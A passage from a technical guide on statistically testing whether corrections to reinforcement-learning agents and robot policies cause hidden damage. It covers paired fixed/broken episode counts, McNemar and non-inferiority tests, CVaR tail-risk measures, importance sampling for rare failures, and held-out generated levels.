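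Repairs may be particularly prone to this kind of damage because their training data comes from failures. In *RECALL* (2026), imitation-trained robot policies forgot severely after fine-tuning only on demonstrations of recovering from difficult situations. These demonstrations contain little of the behaviour that already worked. Mixing in the old data again prevented most of the damage.

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) describes another danger in unvisited states besides forgetting. An agent can abandon a good action because it overestimates a bad one. This can happen when the bad action leads to a state that was absent from the original training data and whose value the agent overestimates. Once the agent visits that state during fine-tuning, an update passes the high estimate back to the bad action, which then looks better than the good one. Cautious estimates for unfamiliar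 states could prevent this, but they often stopped the agent from learning anything new.

Before fine-tuning an agent, developers should save states from every part of the task where they want to preserve its performance, including parts it seldom reaches. If the original agent can't reach those parts, a stronger agent, a hand-written program or a person can play up to them. The original and fine-tuned agents then start from the same saved states. This requires a simulator that can restore saved states. States that another player reached may also be easier or harder than those the agent would reach itself.

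### Weighting rare states by harm

Frequency tells testers how often a failure will happen but not how bad it will be. A score that reflects both has to include a judgement about harm. If a share p_k of episodes are of kind k, a failure in one of them does harm h_k, and the correction changes the failure rate from f_k to f′_k, the expected change in harm per episode is

$$\Delta H=\sum_k p_k\,h_k\,(f'_k-f_k).$$

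A positive total means the correction does more harm than good. It helps to define the kinds of episode by their starting conditions, such as whether a level contains lava, because the correction can't change how often those conditions occur.

In the earlier example, the correction prevented failures in 1.98% of all episodes but caused them in another 0.59%, all in the rare hazard levels. If an ordinary failure has harm 1 and a failure in a hazard level has harm h, then

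$$\Delta H=-0.0198+0.0059h.$$

The correction reduces total harm if h is 3 and increases it if h is 4, and further testing cannot determine which value is right.

The weight given to a hazard is also separate from the number of tests it receives. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would contain about 10 hazard levels, giving a standard error of about 15 percentage points on the corrected agent's failure rate on those levels. Testers could instead run 500 hazard levels and 500 others, which would reduce that error to about 2 points. They would then weight the failure rate for each type of level by how often that type really occurs, so the extra hazard levels wouldn't distort the total. The estimate for ordinary levels would become only slightly less precise.

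The reward function is not a reliable source for the harm weights. For example, solving Sokoban in NetHack earns no immediate reward, but it unlocks equipment that the player needs later. Wołczyk and colleagues leave open how to tell which skills an agent should keep and which it can forget, but someone has to decide this for a deployed agent.

Developers can estimate how often each hazard occurs and how often the agent fails, but they shouldn't set the harm weights alone, since they usually want their correction to pass. The people responsible for the agent's use should set the weights, with advice from experts on the hazards and from people a failure would hurt. If they disagree, testers can calculate the result for each proposed set of weights. In the example, if a group's estimates of h ran from 2 to 10, the correction would be acceptable at one end of that range but not at the other.

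Testers should fix the weights and the list of test states before anyone sees the results, as they do with the correction's scope. Otherwise people can choose between an h of 3 and an h of 4, or between locality scores of 99.5% and 90%, to get the verdict they want. If testing uncovers an unlisted hazard, testers should report it separately from the planned score and add it to the list for every later correction.

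## Counting fixed and broken episodes

Once testers have chosen their starting states, they can run the original and corrected agents from each one with the same random seed, the number that sets a simulator's random events. This is paired testing, and every pair of episodes has one of four outcomes:

| | Corrected agent succeeds | Corrected agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original agent succeeds** | Kept | Broken |
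| **Original agent fails** | Fixed | Still failing |

If F of n pairs are fixed and B are broken, the success rate changes by (F − B)/n. The two success rates give only this difference, so a correction can break many episodes even when the gain is large.

The weight edit by Abbas and Seraj, for example, doubled the robot's successes at picking up eyeglasses. It fixed 31 episodes but broke 9, or 41% of the earlier successes. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a robot benchmark, calls this share conditional regression.

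Two other studies also count fixed and broken episodes. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) changed how a policy represents 65 words or parts of words so that it would understand unusual instructions. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) rewired two almost inactive neurons per task to add a corrective movement when the robot got stuck. All three studies used simulated robots whose policies had learned from demonstrations, but the counting works the same way for agents trained by reward.

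| Edit and task | Pairs | Successes before and after | Fixed | Broken | Earlier successes broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abbas and Seraj, cube then banana | 128 | 27 → 106 | 81 | 2 | 7% |
| Same task, smaller version of the edit | 128 | 19 → 102 | 86 | 3 | 16% |
| Same edit as the first row, eyeglasses | 64 | 22 → 44 | 31 | 9 | 41% |
| Same edit as the first row, cube left of bowl | 64 | 8 → 36 | 33 | 5 | 63% |
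| Zhang, Wang and Lin, reworded instructions | 765 | 660 → 704 | 48 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Coelho and Solowjow, hammer | 200 | 113 → 141 | 41 | 13 | 12% |
| Coelho and Solowjow, bell | 300 | 262 → 290 | 29 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Coelho and Solowjow, basket | 505 | 342 → 426 | 121 | 37 | 11% |

Some episodes would have changed from success to failure even without an edit, and the number of such episodes differs greatly between these experiments. The last column is therefore not a reliable ranking of how much damage each edit did.

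### Why shared seeds stop matching

A seed fixes a list of random numbers, and the simulator uses the next number on the list for each random event. Suppose the platform game uses the 41st number to choose which way an enemy turns. If the corrected agent jumps early and the game uses that number to draw dust under its feet, the enemy's direction will depend on the 42nd number instead. Every later random event in the level may then turn out differently, including events unrelated to the jump.

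*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. In its example, a placebo vaccine has no effect on anyone, but checking whether it worked uses extra random numbers, so the epidemic takes a different course. The paper's remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "enemy 7, step 40". The enemy then gets the same number whatever the agent did before. This should also work for reinforcement learning if the testers can modify the simulator. The agents may still meet different enemies after an early jump, but the correction causes that difference, so the comparison should include it.

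Many policies also choose their actions partly at random. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified robot policy three times from each start. For 39% to 60% of starts, depending on the task, the three runs did not all have the same outcome. When they also fixed the policy's random choices, each of the 100 starts they tried gave the same outcome all three times.

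Tiny differences in rendering can also affect how an episode ends. Zhang, Wang and Lin found that the first camera images in paired episodes sometimes differed by one brightness level in up to 16 values. The original and edited policies chose identical actions when given the same saved images, but their episodes could still end differently.

### The rerun as a baseline for broken episodes

To find out how many episodes would have changed anyway, testers can run the original agent twice from every start. Sheng and colleagues did this to evaluate a recovery routine that takes over for 40 steps when a robot arm stalls. The routine is an addition to the policy rather than a change to its weights, but the comparison works the same way. These are the results for 972 pairs on a hammer task:

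| Compared with the first run | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run with the recovery routine | 63.5% | 29.1% |
| Second run without it | 43.2% | 36.8% |

The second run shows that fewer successes were lost with the routine than without it. Without that run, the routine would appear to have broken 29% of the episodes that used to work. The second run also shows that about two-thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway.

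Comparing a correction with a rerun can also show harm when the net change is uncertain. On another task, a simpler routine that moved the arm back to an earlier position changed the success rate by −5.6 points (95% interval −11.7 to +0.6). But the share of earlier successes that became failures was 12.6 points higher with the routine than with a rerun (interval 0.8 to 24.2).

The next table sorts Abbas and Seraj's reruns of unedited policies in the same way. Here, a "fixed" or "broken" episode is one that had a different outcome when rerun with the same weights.

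| Task | Pairs | First run | Second run | Fixed | Broken | Outcomes changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stacking | 64 | 26 | 23 | 17 | 20 | 58% |
| Stacking, another rerun | 64 | 26 | 35 | 21 | 12 | 52% |
| Stacking, separate experiment | 64 | 24 | 27 | 16 | 13 | 45% |
| Butter on raisin box | 16 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 38% |

They report no such rerun for the eyeglasses. The edited policy failed from 20 of the 64 starts. If its outcomes were unrelated to the original policy's, it would have failed by chance from about 7 of the 22 starts where the original succeeded. It failed from 9 of them, so the broken count is weak evidence that the edit damaged anything.

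The same calculation gives a very different result for Zhang, Wang and Lin. If outcomes before and after the edit were unrelated, about 53 of the 660 earlier successes would have broken, but only 4 did. The edit couldn't directly affect the 430 test instructions that contained none of the edited words, and none of their outcomes changed. With so little noise, the edit probably caused the four broken episodes. Two of the four instructions described a round food container and an upper storage compartment, which suggests a specific confusion to investigate.

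If the simulator and policy behave identically on every run, rerunning the original agent breaks no episodes, so the rerun is not a useful baseline. A harmless change in the agent's actions could still alter the outcome of a close episode. Testers can instead rerun the original agent with different random choices, or compare the correction with a random edit of the same size.

Testers should also rerun each broken start several times with both agents. They should leave the first runs out of this comparison, since they selected these starts because the original agent succeeded and the corrected agent failed. Both agents should run in the same session. When Sheng and colleagues repeated one test eleven times with identical code, the original policy's success rate varied by 14.5 points, more than they would expect from chance, and they don't know why.

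### The exact paired test

The exact McNemar test uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If the correction has no effect on the success rate, each changed pair is equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(F,B)}\binom{F+B}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{F+B},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For the eyeglasses, this is the probability that 40 coin tosses split 31 to 9 or more unevenly, which is 0.0007. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the net gain.

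When Abbas and Seraj first tested their edit on the butter task, it fixed no episodes and broke 4, so p is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. A rerun with unchanged weights fixed none and broke 6, so p is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. The unedited policy therefore did significantly worse on the rerun than on its first run, at the usual threshold of 0.05. They reran this task after it had appeared to show a loss, and the unedited policy's first score of 14 out of 16 may have been lucky.

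An edit can break many episodes and still have a high p-value. In another experiment, Abbas and Seraj changed a single weight that controls when the gripper closes. Across seven tasks, the edit fixed 37 episodes and broke 37, so p is 1. The test can't distinguish a harmless edit in a noisy simulator from one that fixes half the situations it affects and breaks the other half.

To test specifically for damage to working episodes, testers can select the starts where the original agent succeeded in its first run, then apply the test to the original agent's second run and the corrected agent's run from those starts. If only the corrected agent fails in 25 of these pairs and only the original fails in 10, p is 0.017, which suggests that the correction did real damage.

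*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found the exact test too conservative, so it misses some real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. For 4 broken episodes and none fixed, this lowers the p-value from 0.125 to 0.063. With either version, testers should also report the counts, so that readers can see how few episodes a result depends on. *NeutronGym* (2026) does this for agents that design scientific instruments.

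### Setting the largest acceptable loss

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small. On a task where the robot builds a tower of blocks, Abbas and Seraj's edit fixed 7 episodes and broke 8, so successes fell from 15 to 14 of 32. The p-value is 1, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −28 to +22 percentage points, so the edit might have more than halved the policy's success rate on this task.

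Of the 15 other tasks tested with the edit, two improved and 13 showed no significant difference. On four of those 13, the unedited policy never succeeded, so the edit couldn't have made it worse. The other nine had only 16 or 32 pairs of episodes each. If 30% of outcomes change, a test with 32 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 27 percentage points. Even with 256 pairs, the change would have to be about 10 points to be detected as reliably. The results rule out a collapse on the tasks the policy did well on, but not moderate damage.

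A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the people responsible for the agent choose a margin δ, the largest loss in success rate that they would accept. The correction passes only if the data make a larger loss implausible. With enough changed pairs, this means that

$$\frac{F-B}{n}-1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{F+B-(F-B)^2/n}}{n}>-\delta.$$

The left side is a lower 95% confidence bound on the change in success. For the tower of blocks, this bound is −23 points, so the edit fails when the margin is 10 points, even though the ordinary test detected no difference.

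If a share q of outcomes changes, but the correction does no net harm, it takes about 6.2q/δ² pairs to have an 80% chance of passing:

| Largest acceptable loss | Pairs needed if 30% of outcomes change | Pairs needed if 10% change |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 190 | 60 |
| 5 points | 740 | 250 |
| 2 points | 4,600 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 18,500 | 6,200 |

Reducing the noise by two-thirds therefore saves two-thirds of the episodes, which can make it worthwhile to fix the simulator's random numbers.

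Sheng and colleagues used a two-sided version with a margin of 5 points, which they fixed in advance. They called two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lay within the margin. When an interval included zero but extended past the margin, they reported "no difference detected". The margin was more than a third of the only improvement they found, so two methods they called equivalent could still differ noticeably.

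Each control needs its own margin. With only an overall margin of 2 points, an agent that dies in every lava level could still pass if lava levels make up only 1% of all levels.

### When no episode fails

On two of Abbas and Seraj's easiest tasks, both policies succeeded in all 16 episodes. The reported interval for the change runs from zero to zero because they calculated it by resampling the observed pairs. No pair changed, so every resample also shows zero change.

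To get a more useful bound, suppose the agent fails with probability p. It gets through n independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is slightly too high for small n. After 16 clean episodes, the exact bound is 17%. After 20, the approximation gives 15%, so an agent that passes all 20 could still fail about one time in seven. The same applies to successes, so in the skill-removal audit, an edited robot that failed all 20 attempts at the target skill might still succeed up to about 15% of the time.

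If an agent completes n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so testers need about 30,000 such episodes to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so showing that a corrected version falls no more often would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall.

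For broken episodes, n is the number of earlier successes, not the number of pairs. In a further test from 64 new starts, Abbas and Seraj's edit fixed 50 episodes and broke none. But the unedited policy had succeeded from only 5 of those starts, so the upper bound on the share of successes broken is 45%. Zhang, Wang and Lin's 430 unaffected instructions included 411 earlier successes. None of these broke, so the upper bound is 0.7%.

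These bounds apply only to the evaluation distribution that the starts came from. Running the same 20 levels 1,500 times each gives 30,000 episodes but almost no information about other levels. Sheng and colleagues ran each start three times and treated the three runs as a group when calculating intervals, so repeats didn't count as new evidence.

### Testing many controls at once

If a correction harms nothing and testers check 13 independent controls at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni method, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/K, where K is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

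Zhang, Wang and Lin used Holm's method on three separately built edits. The p-values were 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, 0.00018 and 0.011, against thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three improvements remained significant.

Such adjustments are appropriate for claims of improvement, but they can hide damage. With 13 controls, the first threshold is 0.0038, so a control with 8 broken episodes and none fixed (p = 0.0078) would not count as significant. A false alarm requires only some extra episodes, while a missed fault may end up in the deployed agent. Testers should therefore flag every control with a low unadjusted p-value and rerun it from new starts.

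If every control has to pass its own non-inferiority test, the threshold needs no adjustment, because a correction that makes even one control lose more than its margin has at most about a 5% chance of passing them all. But a harmless correction may fail by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 13 independent controls, it has only about a 5% chance of passing all of them. Raising the chance of passing all 13 to 80% takes about 2.3 times as many episodes per control.

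Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good also makes a wrong verdict more likely. Sequential tests account for repeated checks, so testers can stop early when the answer is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests needed considerably fewer trials than fixed-size tests to compare robot policies. Testers who use a sequential test should still decide on the stopping rule and each control's margin before the first episode.

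## Measuring the worst outcomes

Counting fixed and broken episodes treats all failures alike. A robot arm that stops short of the bowl and one that knocks the bowl off the table both count as failures. A correction can therefore break no episodes and still do damage by making existing failures much worse. To detect this, testers have to measure how bad the worst episodes are as well as how many episodes fail.

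### Five measures of a bad outcome

Let G be an episode's return, and G₁ to Gₙ the returns in a test of n episodes. Some environments also record a cost at each step, such as 1 for touching a hazard, and set a budget d for the episode's total cost C.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk (VaR) at level α | $\min\{x:\Pr(G\le x)\ge\alpha\}$ | What return marks the edge of the worst share α of episodes? |
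| CVaR at level α | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du$ | How bad are those episodes on average? |
| Worst observed return | $\min_i G_i$ | How bad did it get in this test? |
| Failure probability | $\Pr(\text{failure})$ | How often does the agent fail? |
| Cost-constraint violation rate | $\Pr(C>d)$ | How often does the agent exceed its budget for harm? |

Value at risk at 5% is the 5th percentile of the returns. It doesn't depend on how far below that point the worst episodes fall, but CVaR does. To estimate CVaR at 5% from 1,000 episodes, testers sort the returns and average the lowest 50.

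A common shortcut instead averages every return at or below the value at risk. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that this shortcut can give a different answer when many outcomes tie, as they often do in games with a fixed prize for winning.

The worst observed return gets lower as a test gets longer, so testers should compare it only between tests of the same size.

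### A thousand episodes before and after a correction

Suppose a game awards 10 points for reaching the exit, adds a small bonus for speed and deducts points for damage along the way. In 1,000 episodes, the original agent scores 10 points in 990 and 0 in the other ten. The corrected agent is faster and scores 10.2 points in 990 episodes, but it scores −20 in the other ten.

| Measure | Original agent | Corrected agent |
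|---|---:|---:|
| Mean return | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Value at risk at 5% | 10 | 10.2 |
| CVaR at 5% | 8 | 4.16 |
| CVaR at 1% | 0 | −20 |
| Worst observed return | 0 | −20 |
| Episodes returning 0 or less | 1% | 1% |

The 990 faster episodes gain 198 points in total and the ten bad ones lose 200, so the mean barely changes. The 5th percentile improves because only 1% of episodes went badly, and the failure rate stays the same. CVaR at 5% averages the ten bad episodes with 40 good ones, and it falls from 8 to 4.16 after the correction. The shortcut of averaging all episodes at or below the 5th percentile would give 9.90 both times, because every episode meets that condition.

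At exactly 1%, value at risk is ambiguous because any number between 0 and 10 separates the original agent's worst 1% of episodes from the rest. The lowest such number falls from 0 to −20 after the correction, while the highest rises from 10 to 10.2. Two software packages with different conventions could therefore report opposite changes from the same data, but CVaR doesn't depend on the convention.

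The CVaR level determines how bad an outcome has to be before the measure falls. If the ten bad episodes returned x instead of −20, the mean would fall only for x below −19.8, CVaR at 10% for x below −1.8, and CVaR at 5% for x below −0.8. CVaR at 1% would fall for any negative x.

But CVaR at a very low level can miss an increase in the number of failures. If the share of episodes that fail with a return of 0 rose from 1% to 3%, CVaR at 1% would stay at 0, while CVaR at 5% would fall from 8 to 4. At least two levels, chosen before the test, are therefore worth reporting.

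The reward scale matters just as much. If the designer had scored the same physical damage as −1 instead of −20, CVaR at 5% would fall only from 8 to 7.96 and the mean would rise to 10.09. Hardly anyone would notice the damage from those scores.

CVaR can also contain less new information than it seems to. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, show that if returns below the best possible one, G_max, occur in less than a share α of episodes, then

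$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{J-(1-\alpha)\,G_{\max}}{\alpha},$$

where J is the mean return. The formula gives the same 8 and 4.16. In this situation, CVaR at 5% depends only on the mean and the best return. It reveals the damage because it removes most of the small gain on ordinary episodes that had offset the losses.

### Risk across episodes and risk across training runs

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk by CVaR. They applied both measures to repeated episodes of one trained agent and to the results of repeated training runs. They also proposed measures of sudden drops in performance during training.

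The interquartile range excludes the tails. In the 1,000-episode example, it is zero for both agents, so they would appear equally reliable in a report that gave only the spread.

Chan and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 30 times on each simulated movement task, then ran each trained agent for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their trained agents were relatively unreliable, doing poorly on both spread and risk.

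Risk across training runs is CVaR applied to the final performance of many separately trained agents. It shows how bad the result might be if developers repeated the training. Risk across episodes measures how bad one agent's worst episodes are, which is what matters once developers have chosen the agent to deploy.

A fine-tuning procedure can be risky across runs but not across each agent's episodes, or the reverse. Suppose developers repeat a procedure ten times. Nine of the agents earn 10 points in every episode, and one earns 2. CVaR at 10% across runs is 2, so the procedure is risky, but the developers can deploy one of the nine good agents. With another procedure, all ten agents average 9.90, so there is no risk across runs, yet each agent may earn −20 in 1% of its episodes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a recent study of agents that defend computer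 networks, also distinguishes these two risks.

### How few episodes decide the result

A test with 100 episodes estimates CVaR at 10% from the ten worst episodes. The precision depends mainly on the number of episodes in the tail, α × n, where α is the CVaR level and n is the total number of episodes, as in the error bound for bounded returns in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020). Estimating CVaR at 1% with similar precision therefore takes roughly ten times as many episodes.

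Even a test of 1,000 episodes gives a noisy estimate of CVaR at 5%. If the corrected agent's true rate of bad episodes is 1%, the test will contain ten bad episodes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Each additional bad episode lowers the estimate by 0.6 points, so the standard error is about 1.9 points.

The estimate is even worse at 1%. A test with seven bad episodes gives −10.94 instead of −20, while a test with 13 still gives −20. The errors go in only one direction, so the usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't apply. Bourigault and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantees by requiring that the tail's cutoff not fall exactly on the boundary between two outcomes.

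To decide whether a correction made the tail worse, testers need an interval for the difference between two CVaRs. If they ran both agents from the same starts, they can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw n pairs at random from the n observed pairs, allowing repeats.
2. Compute each agent's CVaR on the drawn pairs and subtract the original agent's from the corrected agent's.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

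Another method works whether or not the two samples are related. Testers compute a separate 97.5% interval for each agent, from L₁ to U₁ for the corrected agent and from L₂ to U₂ for the original. The difference then lies between L₁ − U₂ and U₁ − L₂ with at least 95% confidence. *Nonparametric methods for comparing distribution functionals for dependent samples* (2025) develops this approach for measures of inequality rather than CVaR, and notes that the resulting intervals tend to be too wide.

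The table shows the approximate effect of the choice in the 1,000-episode example, where CVaR at 5% fell by 3.84. The paired row assumes that both agents go wrong from the same ten starts.

| Method | 95% interval for the change in CVaR at 5% |
|---|---:|
| Paired episodes | −6.3 to −1.4 |
| Unrelated episodes | −7.8 to 0.1 |
| Two separate intervals combined | −9.5 to 1.8 |

Only the paired comparison shows that something got worse. Pairing would help much less if the agents went wrong from different starting points.

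As with success counts, the bootstrap gives a far too optimistic interval if no observed episode went badly. A guaranteed bound avoids this by assuming the worst about what the test might have missed. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derives such bounds from the largest likely gap between the observed and true distributions. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, that gap is about 3.9% of episodes. If all of those returned −20, the corrected agent's CVaR at 5% could be as low as −19.2, so the bound is valid but almost useless at this sample size.

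Extreme value theory extrapolates by fitting a standard curve to the returns beyond some threshold. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used it to train agents that hedge financial risk. These agents lost less in extreme scenarios than agents trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate. Market losses vary smoothly, but when an agent's returns jump straight from 10 to −20, there are no intermediate values from which to extrapolate.

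### Estimating rare failures without millions of episodes

Random testing is slow when failures are rare, since ruling out a failure rate above p takes about 3/p clean episodes. Importance sampling generalises the earlier idea of running extra hazard levels and weighting the results by how often those levels really occur. If starting condition x normally has probability P(x) and the test uses probability q(x), the estimated failure rate is

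$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where c_i is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one level in 10,000 has a moving platform above lava, and the agent fails on half of these levels and nowhere else. Its failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so testers who sample levels at random need about 200,000 episodes to see ten failures. If they put the moving platform in one level in ten, they see about ten failures in 200 episodes. These levels are now 1,000 times more common, so testers count each failure as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is again 1 in 20,000.

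This requires testers to know which situations are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures from an episode's starting conditions. They tested the method on their simulated humanoid and on a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall. The finished humanoid fell so rarely that collecting enough of its falls would have taken longer than training it. They therefore trained the network on episodes recorded during the agent's training, when earlier versions failed more often. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions as inputs.

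To choose tests, they drew a normal starting condition x and kept it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure. They ran the agent only from the starts they kept. With a perfect predictor, the square root minimises the variance of the estimate. The formula becomes

$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{\sqrt{f(x_i)}},$$

where Z is the average of √f(x) over normal starts, which testers can compute without running the agent. Halving every prediction changes nothing, because the effect on Z cancels the effect on the weights. The predictor therefore only has to learn which starts are more dangerous than others, and weaker agents can provide that information.

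Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. This took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, and the final version wasn't the safest. Developers who correct an agent by fine-tuning should therefore test several saved versions rather than assume the last one is best.

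Changing only the starting conditions doesn't help much if failures depend on what happens later, such as an enemy turning at the wrong moment. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method that makes dangerous events more likely throughout an episode, depending on the current state. Bourigault and colleagues use a simulator that can restart from any state to sample single steps, concentrating on those that most affect the estimate of CVaR. In a small grid world beside a cliff, their method reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with running complete episodes for the same total number of steps.

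Importance sampling deliberately causes failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. For robots and cars, importance sampling should therefore be done in a simulator.

### Failures that the predictor has never seen

A predictor trained on the original agent can miss failures that the correction introduced. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough if the tested agent's failures look nothing like those of the agents used for training. When the predictor wrongly rates a start as safe, a small test will often underestimate the failure rate.

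The error can make importance sampling worse than random testing. Suppose 10% of levels have wide gaps, and the predictor estimates that the agent has a 25% chance of failing on those levels and a 0.01% chance on all others. After the correction, the agent always fails on one lava layout, which makes up 0.1% of levels, but the predictor still rates that layout as safe.

A random test of 1,000 episodes would include the layout once on average. The predictor's test keeps half of the wide-gap levels but only 1% of the others, so it would include the layout 0.17 times on average, and about 84% of such tests would miss it. If a test included it once, that failure would add 0.59 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, about six times the true amount.

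No experiment seems to have measured how often this happens after a correction. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out that developers often choose test scenarios with a stand-in model because the real car's driving program isn't available. If the stand-in behaves differently from the car, the chosen set will leave out some scenarios that are critical for the car.

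To fix this, they draw a large share of the first tests, such as half, from outside the chosen set. They then update the predictions after each test. In a simulated case where another car cuts in, this made testing 10 to 100 times as efficient as using a fixed set. That case had only two variables, so the gain may be smaller in a more complicated environment.

Testers can do the same for a corrected agent by drawing half of the episodes at random and half with the predictor. This limits each failure's weight to at most 2, which prevents the large overestimates. But in the lava example, 56% of tests with 1,000 episodes would still miss the new failure.

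Bourigault and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixing when they tested language models that review their own answers. They used a small initial sample to decide where to concentrate, but it sometimes missed the rare outcomes that mattered. In the worst tenth of cases, the variance was then at least 136 times the best achievable. Averaging the targeted plan with one based on how often each step occurs reduced this figure to 5.8.

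It would be better to train the predictor on failures of weaker versions of the corrected agent. Fine-tuning automatically produces these as checkpoints saved during training. After a single weight edit, developers could create them by applying the same edit at greater strengths or adding noise to the corrected agent's actions. This extension of the method is untested, and it still assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar places to the corrected agent.

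### Harm that the reward leaves out

Tail measures based on return reflect only what the reward measures. In the platform game from the first section, every failure earns zero, whether the agent gets stuck or lands in lava. The correction made levels with hazards far more dangerous but reduced failures overall, so CVaR at 5% rose from 0.008 to 0.286, which looks like a clear improvement. CVaR at 1% is zero for both agents.

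Ordinary failures fill the tail and hide the new ones. Testers can avoid this by measuring the tail separately for each control, so that hazard levels have their own figure. If a game scores success as 1 and failure as 0, the failure rate p is enough, because CVaR over the worst fraction α of episodes is 1 − p/α, or zero if p is above α.

If the reward doesn't reflect the damage, testers need to measure cost separately. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a cost budget of 25 per episode. An agent incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but it exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes, and the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is 100.

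They then tested agents trained with five standard algorithms that limit average cost. On one navigation task, agents trained with an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, but their worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. None of the algorithms met the budget in the worst 10% of episodes on any of the three navigation tasks. On simulated walking and running tasks, however, several methods kept the worst episodes within budget while still earning high returns. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained agents met the budget on average but exceeded it in their worst episodes.

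Return can also stay steady while the cost rises. When Tetteh and Fleming trained one agent with a single hazard and another with eight, both earned about 27 points, but the average cost in the worst 10% of episodes rose from 41 to 177. They trained only one agent for each number of hazards, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Developers who find that an agent's worst episodes have high costs may want to correct it again with a heavier penalty on cost. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of tightening the constraint on a navigation task with many hazards. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130. Testers who look only at cost could mistake such an agent for a safer one if its mean cost falls, so they should report return, mean cost and the costs of the worst episodes together.

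A cost signal also misses any harm that nobody thought to record. If the cost counts collisions with enemies but not burns from lava, an agent that lands in lava on every hazard level can still have zero recorded cost. Before the test, testers can deliberately fail on each listed hazard and check that the recorded cost rises.

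## Testing on generated levels the agent has never seen

Counts of broken episodes and measures of the worst outcomes cover only the levels that testers ran. A correction built around those same levels may do worse on others. Many games and simulators can generate new levels on demand, so testers can check for this.

In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a random seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. In the platform game, the seed would determine the level's length and the positions of its gaps, lava pools and enemies. A held-out level is a generated level that developers did not use to train the agent or to design or select the correction.

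### Separate seeds for each job

The best-known source of generated levels is Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI released in 2019. In older benchmarks such as the Atari games, agents keep meeting almost identical states, so a high score may reflect a memorised route rather than a skill. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) proposed training on a limited set of levels and testing on the generator's full range. Researchers now often exclude the training levels from the test set. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on levels from 200 onwards.

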